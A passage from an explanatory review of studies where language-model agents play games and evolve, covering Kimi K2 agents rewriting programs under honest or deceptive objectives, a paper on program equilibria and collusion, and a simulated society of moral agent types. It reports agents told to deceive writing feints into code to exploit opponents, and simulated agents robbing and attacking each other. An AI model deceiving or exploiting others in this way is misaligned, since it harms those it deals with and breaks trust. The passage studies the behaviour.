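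Agents running on Kimi K2 then played each other repeatedly, rewriting their programs ten times. The experimenters gave each agent one of three objectives: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception wherever it helped. Before each revision, an agent could read its opponent's previous program but not the instruction the opponent had been given. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write feints into their code, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

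The same work also analyses how a population that starts with these three objectives evolves, so it combines readable code with selection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) instead fixes a library of eight programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and identifies which programs agents would choose in equilibrium. A language model helped to prove what happens when each pair meets. The analysis leaves out programs that do strictly worse than another in every match, because they can't change the equilibria. They could still matter under selection, because a program that is dying out can help one of its rivals to grow.

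### Inherited motives that others can see

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the agents' motives visible. They simulated a hunter-gatherer society of eight agents, two of each moral type. *Universal* agents cared about everyone, *reciprocal* agents about those who shared their concern for others, *kin-focused* agents about their families, and *selfish* agents only about themselves. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have offspring, which inherited their parent's type exactly. A type spread if its members survived and reproduced, without any selection by the experimenters.

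In most settings, every agent could see the others' types. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food, types visible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less communication, types visible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
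| Plentiful food, types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over all 20 runs, universal agents survived 12 times, reciprocal agents 10 times, kin-focused agents 8 times and selfish agents 4 times. Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable. But kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful and types were visible, and they also survived most often when the researchers repeated that setting with two other models.

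Visible types did change how agents treated each other. When food was scarce, some kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. Selfish agents also attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never share and was therefore a dangerous competitor. This is the opposite of a secret handshake, in which agents recognise their own kind and cooperate.

The comparison between visible and hidden types is harder to interpret. Models of conditional cooperation suggest that reciprocal agents should do better when they can see other agents' types, but they survived in two of eight runs with visible types and two of four with hidden types. Universal agents survived in four of eight runs with visible types and all four with hidden types. Zhou and colleagues explain that universal agents never have to judge others, so they can't misjudge them, while reciprocal agents sometimes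 mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. But universal agents survived in eight of the twelve runs overall, and even if hiding types made no difference, there would be about a one in seven chance that those eight included all four hidden runs.

The poor record of selfish agents also depends partly on how the researchers defined them. Selfish agents had offspring but didn't care for them, and newborns in this world usually needed food from a parent to survive. A selfish agent that fed its young might have lasted longer, though it would have been hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one. Offspring also never differed from their parents, so selection could only change how common the four original types were, not produce new ones.
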